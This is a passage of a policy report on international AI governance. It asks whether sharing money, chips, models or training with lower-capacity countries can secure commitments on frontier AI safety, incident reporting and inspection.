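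Responding to misuse requires the most member countries. If someone in one country uses a model on a server in a second to attack a bank in a third, police in the third need help from the other two. A refusal by either may stop the investigation. Universal membership would help where a government is willing to cooperate but lacks the staff. It wouldn't completely solve the problem, because some governments protect hackers who serve their interests.

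Deployment rules need the least international agreement. Italy's data protection authority showed this in 2023, when it temporarily stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT there. OpenAI added privacy information and age checks, and the service returned within about a month. Small markets such as Barbados would have a better chance of getting a company to make such changes if they acted together.

### What leverage do minerals, energy and markets give?

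A country that an agreement doesn't strictly need may still be able to influence it by withholding something. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has linked AI to its minerals at the UN, mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt and can move that market. The price more than doubled as the country suspended exports in February 2025 and then replaced the ban with quotas that October.

Congo's cobalt gives it limited leverage over AI. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and electronics, and chipmakers use very little of it, so an export ban would hurt carmakers far more than OpenAI. Many battery makers can switch to designs without cobalt, and Chinese companies own many of Congo's largest mines. Congo is also a leading producer of tantalum, which electronics makers use in small components, but buyers can get some of that from Rwanda, Brazil and Nigeria.

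Jahangir and Hendrix report that South Africa's foreign minister wants African countries to process more of their minerals at home. If they did, they would have more to withhold, but building the refineries would take years. For now, minerals are more likely to win these governments investment, or perhaps a seat in negotiations, than a change in how American companies train their models.

The Gulf states have more direct leverage because they have energy, money and sites ready for data centres. Alexander was broadly optimistic about the region in February 2026 and, after war broke out, still thought it kept its advantages (*Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, 2026). But Gulf data centres run mostly on American chips, so the US government could stop further deliveries if it disliked how the Gulf states used them.

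That leaves the Gulf states with the most influence over inspection. A host government can let inspectors into a building or keep them out, regardless of who made the chips. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed the Call for Control, so they could offer to open their large sites to inspectors from the start. Refusing inspections would also give them bargaining power, and more of it in 2027, when the region should have nearly three times its 2025 capacity.

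India's main asset is its market of more than 1.4 billion people, and it has restricted access to that market before. In 2020, during a border conflict with China, it banned TikTok, which had around 200 million Indian users. India could use the threat of a similar ban to make foreign developers report incidents or test their models in Hindi. But many Indian users pay little or nothing for AI, so a banned developer would lose less revenue than one might expect from the number of users. A ban would also hurt India's software industry, which depends on the same models. And since India's foreign minister has defended each country's right to develop its own models, India would probably use its influence to protect that right as much as to restrict frontier AI.

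These countries would all be stronger if they acted together. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told the New Delhi meeting that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, according to Digital Watch. Even if the United States and China are both counted as leaders, the other countries have almost four-fifths of the world's people and more than half of its economic output. However, each of them would gain by letting the others make demands on developers while it attracted the data centres. If Saudi Arabia insisted on inspections and India didn't, for example, some developers would build in India.

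### Starting small and admitting others later

The obvious compromise is to begin with the countries a task needs now and add others later. Whether the other countries have reason to object depends largely on whom the founders restrain. If the United States and China limited only their own companies, Kenya would have little reason to complain about not being consulted. Under the strict proposal, however, a handful of founders would in effect write the rules for Kenyan researchers too. If Kenya joined, a university in Nairobi that wanted 20 H100s, worth about $625,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If Kenya stayed out, export controls could prevent the university from buying them at all.

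Latecomers have good reason to expect this. Okolo and Raji write that the OECD's AI principles are gaining momentum without most Global Majority countries. The OECD adopted them in 2019 with the support of 42 countries, and Digital Watch puts the current number at 50. Eight additions in almost seven years is slow, especially for nonbinding principles.

Cybercrime offers a closer precedent. The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001, after its members had drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. About 80 countries have joined, so a treaty can start small and grow. But India has stayed out, partly because it had no role in the drafting, and Brazil, which had the same objection, didn't join until 2022. Russia promoted a UN alternative, partly because it disliked the access that the Budapest Convention gives foreign investigators. The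 General Assembly adopted the alternative in December 2024, so there are now two treaties with overlapping duties. The delay in gaining members did harm because fighting cybercrime requires almost every country to cooperate, as does preventing the misuse of AI.

Pressure can get countries to join faster. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with more suspicion. It has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It has found in its own assessments that countries have been much better at passing the required laws than at making them work. A coalition of chip-supplying countries could probably get similarly wide formal acceptance, but with similarly weak enforcement.

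Founders could reduce the objection by leaving some decisions open. They could agree to renegotiate the rules once a certain number of countries had joined, and give newcomers a full vote on the changes. A voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's, which requires majorities of both developed and developing countries, would protect latecomers further. Regional groups could take part from the start so that small countries didn't each need a delegation. Southeast Asian governments could use the ASEAN AI Safety Network, set up under Malaysia's chairmanship in 2025. Sharing control this way would be more realistic for incident reports and deployment rules than for training limits, because founders have less at stake in reporting and deployment and need newcomers more.

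The G20 could be a reasonable place to start. Britain will hold its presidency in 2027 and wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The group includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, so it covers the main developers and several other countries with leverage. It leaves out Taiwan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which a chip-tracking system would need. It also works by consensus, so the United States could block any proposal it opposed.

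## Does sharing AI capacity buy safety commitments?

No public case yet shows a government accepting a commitment on frontier AI safety in return for money, chips or models. The United States has traded chips for promises about security and investment. China has offered training without any public safety conditions, and the UN has proposed a fund that would pay countries for building capacity. None of the three has required safety commitments in return, so nobody has really tested whether sharing capacity can secure them.

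*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to share AI's gains: resources such as compute, access to AI systems, and part of the profits. One reason it gives for sharing is to strengthen partnerships on AI governance. Whether a country receives a service, a chip or a model's weights also matters for safety, because a supplier can take back only some of these.

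### The Global Fund for AI

A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) then proposed starting with $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres set the target at $3 billion in New Delhi in February 2026 and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The target is also about 1% of private investment in American AI in 2025, which Cai and Guan report as $285.9 billion.

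The Fund would start with countries that have few specialists, little compute and usually no national AI strategy. Over two to four years, it would help them acquire basic computing power, useful data, trained staff and a plan. It could pay in stages, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. If it divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million, or about $8 million a year over four years. That is slightly less than the average annual budget of an AI safety institute.

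The payments would depend on capacity milestones, not safety commitments. Under the UN's design, donated services and expertise should also fit "shared normative commitments", but the design doesn't define them. The Fund could still help safety by paying for tests. One percent of $3 billion would buy about 1,250 tests like the one done on the Swahili health chatbot.

The Fund is not yet operating. *Objective 5.9*, a United Nations page that tracks the organisation's digital promises, marks the first milestone as "Completed", but this only required submitting a report. In July 2026, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the Fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Before the Bridgetown summit in November, Global Issues reported that the organisers expected pledges there, but Xinhua's account of the summit mentions none for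 the Fund.

One UN idea for raising the money is to ask big technology platforms to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions, which is roughly a year of online retail sales worldwide. Nearly every large platform would therefore have to agree to donate.

### Regional chip pools and Chinese training

The regional pools of AI chips proposed at Bridgetown are at an even earlier stage. Xinhua reports that governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide a basic level of computing power, but gives no size, site or budget for the pools. Nigeria had made a similar proposal for Africa a month earlier, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*.

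A pool wouldn't have to be very expensive. At the 2025 price used earlier, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $31 million, plus the building, electricity and staff. Ten countries could share them, although the host could cut off the other nine in a dispute. Neither proposal is known to include a safety condition.

China has delivered more. In September 2024, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised ten AI training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, and a workshop in Shanghai that month drew participants from dozens of countries. China is also among more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity-building, according to Eastleigh Voice. In *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, Chen (2026) describes Beijing as offering training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global governance.

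The training comes with no public requirement to test or restrict models. Countries also don't have to promise anything to use Chinese open-weight models, which are probably China's most valuable contribution. China can stop running courses, and its companies can stop releasing new models, but neither can take back what people have already learned or downloaded.

### What American chips have bought

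The United States mostly offers to sell AI capacity. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote "full-stack" exports, which combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Government loans and guarantees can help foreign buyers pay for them. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

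The largest deals have been with the Gulf states. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to America's, stop chips from reaching unauthorised users, and finance American data centres at least as large as its own. That November, the US Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

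The Emirates deal shows that a government will accept demanding conditions to get chips. The United States asked for investment and for protection against theft and smuggling, but it did not ask the Emirates to test models for dangerous capabilities or report AI incidents.

G42 is the closest case to a transfer of AI capacity followed by a safety commitment. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The deal included assurances to the US and UAE governments about secure and responsible AI. A month later, G42 signed the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit, and in early 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks.

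G42 might well have signed without the Microsoft deal, although the timing is suggestive. Fifteen other companies signed in Seoul, including the Technology Innovation Institute, also from Abu Dhabi, and China's Zhipu AI, neither of which had a comparable deal with Microsoft. And because G42 is a company, its signature is weak evidence of what a government would accept.

The table compares the main offers. "Withdraw" means stopping something a country already uses or expects to receive.

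| What is shared | Main example | Delivered? | Safety commitment in return? | Who could withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Global Fund for AI | No | No, only capacity milestones | Donors |
| Compute | Regional chip pools | No | None specified | The host country or funders |
| Chips | American sales to the Gulf | In part | No, but strict security terms | The US government, for future deliveries |
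| Model access | Commercial online services | Yes | No, but users accept the developer's terms | The developer or its home government |
| Open weights | Chinese and American models | Yes | No | Nobody, after download |
| Training | Chinese courses | Yes | No public condition | China, for future courses |
| A say in decisions | WAICO membership | In part | Only a general aim of safe AI | The organisation's members |

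### Did chip controls change anyone's position on safety?

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. The United States and 18 partners could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, including the Democratic Republic of Congo, faced a near-total ban. All other countries were in the middle tier, with a default limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027.

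Countries in the middle tier could double their limit through an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. This explicitly offered compute in return for commitments, but again the commitments weren't about testing or limiting models. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Older licensing rules still required Gulf states to get permission to buy advanced chips, but generally not India or Kenya. The administration also made bilateral deals, such as the one with the Emirates. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, but he did not require any commitment on AI safety in return.

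The State Department launched Pax Silica later the same month to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its nonbinding declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India joined at the New Delhi summit in February. The declaration is about trusted suppliers and investment, and members don't have to accept common tests for frontier models. Much of the American debate about sharing compute has a similar focus. For instance, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

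In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) write that chip controls weaken countries' "capability and willingness" to take part in AI safety governance. The effect on capability is plausible, since a country with fewer chips can run fewer tests, but the report gives no evidence for the effect on willingness.

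China's record doesn't fit well with the idea that countries make safety commitments in return for access to AI capacity. The United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. At talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. But that November, with the controls still in place, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The looser controls of December 2025 didn't noticeably help, since China was not among the first signatories of either frontier safety appeal in 2026.

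The middle tier provides another rough test. Seven of the countries that signed the Call for Control of frontier AI at its launch were outside Europe, Canada and Australia, and all seven had been in the middle tier. Any resentment they felt didn't stop them from signing. But the rule never took full effect, and they signed 16 months after its repeal, so lasting limits might still have made them less cooperative.

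Membership in Pax Silica doesn't seem to have determined countries' positions on safety either. Members Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call at launch, but India, also a member, did not sign. The Emirates is the most informative case because it depends heavily on American chips and still signed an appeal that the United States did not sign. The United States may have had too little leverage to prevent this, or may not have tried to use it.

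### How countries could trade benefits for safety

Several researchers have proposed a more direct exchange. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The allies' control over chips would give other governments a reason to join.

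*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a way to check compliance. An international agency would certify countries whose rules for frontier AI met a common standard, and suppliers would sell advanced chips only to those countries. The agency would monitor domestic regulators, who would assess the risks of large training runs and collect reports on how data centres used their chips.

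Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) also propose using access to markets. In their plan, an international organisation would certify countries, and members would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed certification. The organisation would audit governments, not individual companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities.

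All three proposals are mainly about countries that might train powerful models. The United Arab Emirates would have to regulate its developers to keep receiving chips, so its promise would have some value for safety. The same promise from Malawi, where nobody trains frontier models, would require little of its government and hardly improve safety.

For a low-capacity country, incident reports and action against criminals would be more useful conditions, for the reasons in the earlier example of side payments. Suppose a group of frontier states offered Ghana $1 million a year in compute credits if it agreed to report serious AI incidents. The deal could work like this:

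1. The frontier states pay to train the staff of a small reporting office, and place the first year's credits with an independent body.
2. Ghana opens the office and requires hospitals, banks and AI suppliers to report serious failures to it. An outside assessor checks that it is open and has legal powers, and the independent body releases half the credits.
3. During the year, the assessor sends the office 20 realistic but invented reports through hospitals and banks that have agreed to help.
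4. If the office records at least 16 of them correctly and passes them on in time, Ghana receives the other half.
5. If it fails, Ghana gets help and another chance before it loses the remaining credits.

This check would separate good offices from bad ones fairly well. An office that handled 90% of reports properly would pass about 96% of the time, while one that handled only half properly would pass less than 1% of the time. But the check would miss incidents that hospitals and companies never reported, so the assessor would also need to interview some of them. It would be even harder to verify whether police acted against criminals, since a slow investigation can have many causes.

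Conditions have worked before when the reward was large enough. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier found that governments seeking to join the European Union in the 1990s and 2000s adopted EU rules mainly when the promise of membership was credible and they could bear the political damage at home. A million dollars of compute credits is a tiny reward by comparison, so it would probably secure only undemanding commitments like incident reporting.

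### Would rival offers undermine the conditions?

Competition between suppliers leaves little room for demanding conditions, because a government can avoid a condition if another supplier offers something similar without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American AI services are worth 8 to a country and Chinese ones are worth 6, but only the American offer requires safety measures, which would reduce its value by 5. The country would gain 3 from the American offer and 6 from the Chinese one, so it would choose China. It would accept the American condition only if the measures reduced the offer's value by less than 2, the original difference between the two offers.

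Some recipients already want to put off regulation. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with China and others, according to Chen. Suppliers that want more customers are also unlikely to turn many away for lacking an incident office. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up, allAfrica reports.

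The United States and China could solve the problem by attaching the same condition to their offers, but they would first have to agree on it. Otherwise, conditions will work best when they are easy to meet, or when one supplier's product is much better than the alternatives. Such a lead may not last, because the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

### Would sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

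A country that receives more AI capacity can also misuse it, or fail to stop others from doing so. The risk depends on what the supplier shares. With an online service, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, monitor for abuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw the service from a whole country, as OpenAI did in July 2024 when it cut off developers in China. These controls are imperfect, but they don't exist for a model people have downloaded.

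Chips fall somewhere in between, because the supplier can't take them back but can stop sending replacements. Researchers are also working on chips that can confirm their own location. A shared pool makes oversight easier because its operator can see who runs each job and how much compute it uses. Some oversight would be necessary, since a pool of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about a month, enough to reach the training limit in the strictest of the proposed treaties. The operator could let universities run models freely but require approval for any job above a set threshold, for example 10²³ calculations.

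The added danger also depends on what people can already get. If a donor gives Malawi an open-weight model that anyone can download, the gift adds very little danger. Giving it enough chips to run thousands of copies of that model might add more, because a large fraud campaign needs compute as well as weights. Small safety filters for African languages are probably among the safest things to share as weights. A monitored service is a better way to share the most capable models than handing over their weights.

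A government's request for AI capacity can also reveal its intentions, as requests for nuclear technical aid can. A security agency's request for thousands of unmonitored chips should go through a different approval process from a health ministry's request for a chatbot.

### Would it deepen dependence?

A service is safer to share if the supplier can cut it off, but that power also makes recipients distrust the service. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara that India had not imposed. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Losing an AI diagnostic service for a week could seriously harm a hospital that relied on it.

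*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) applies this worry to the Global Fund. If technology companies contribute cloud services, models and training, countries may end up with more AI but remain tied to the same companies. Even a locally owned data centre may run on Nvidia chips, American cloud software and OpenAI models. When donated credits run out, the company that gave them may be the only practical supplier.

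Part of the answer is to make it easier to switch suppliers. Cai and Guan want cooperation agreements to include "non-lock-in" clauses, which could let a health ministry take its data and test results to another supplier. The South Centre favours open-source AI for the same reason. Countries could also build more together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries outside the United States and China share the early, most expensive stage of training, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the two leaders, but that middle powers can preserve some choice by working together. Neither plan would help Malawi much unless the richer members gave it access.

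These remedies weaken a supplier's leverage to enforce safety conditions. If Ghana can easily switch to another service, a threat to withdraw the first one won't matter much. A reasonable compromise would be to limit what the supplier can withdraw. If the recipient broke a safety commitment, the supplier could refuse new compute credits but would have to keep existing hospital services running for a year. An independent panel could decide whether a breach had occurred, so that the supplier couldn't use a trade dispute or a UN vote as an excuse to withdraw support.

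### Would it reward delay, or go unpaid?

Paying governments to comply can encourage them to wait for the money, a problem that also affected the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. In AI, a government that planned to open an incident office might postpone it until the Global Fund offered to pay. Donors could reduce this incentive by also covering the running costs of existing offices, so that a country such as Ghana would lose money by waiting. This would cost more, since some money would go to governments that would have acted anyway, but incident offices are cheap.

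Unpaid promises are probably a bigger risk. The UN's 2025 paper on financing warns that several recent announcements of money for AI capacity didn't clearly identify the source of the money. The largest for developing countries was a $60 billion African fund, which governments and companies endorsed at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. The UN calculates that even if all of it arrived and reached every African country, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent international announcements. Governments that have seen climate finance arrive late have good reason to ask for the AI money before they change their laws.

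One possible solution is to copy vaccine bonds. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10–20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money straight away. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years. The UN suggests similar bonds for AI. If the Global Fund had cash from bonds before it made any offers, a country like Ghana wouldn't have to guess whether a future parliament in London or Berlin would keep paying.

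Debt relief could achieve something similar without new cash. The UN proposes that creditors cancel part of a country's debt if it invests an equivalent amount in AI capacity. Creditors could extend the deal to testing and incident reporting, cancelling the first part when the country opened its incident office and more after each successful check. Each cancellation would be hard to reverse, which would reassure the debtor, and creditors would limit their risk by cancelling debt only as the country complied.
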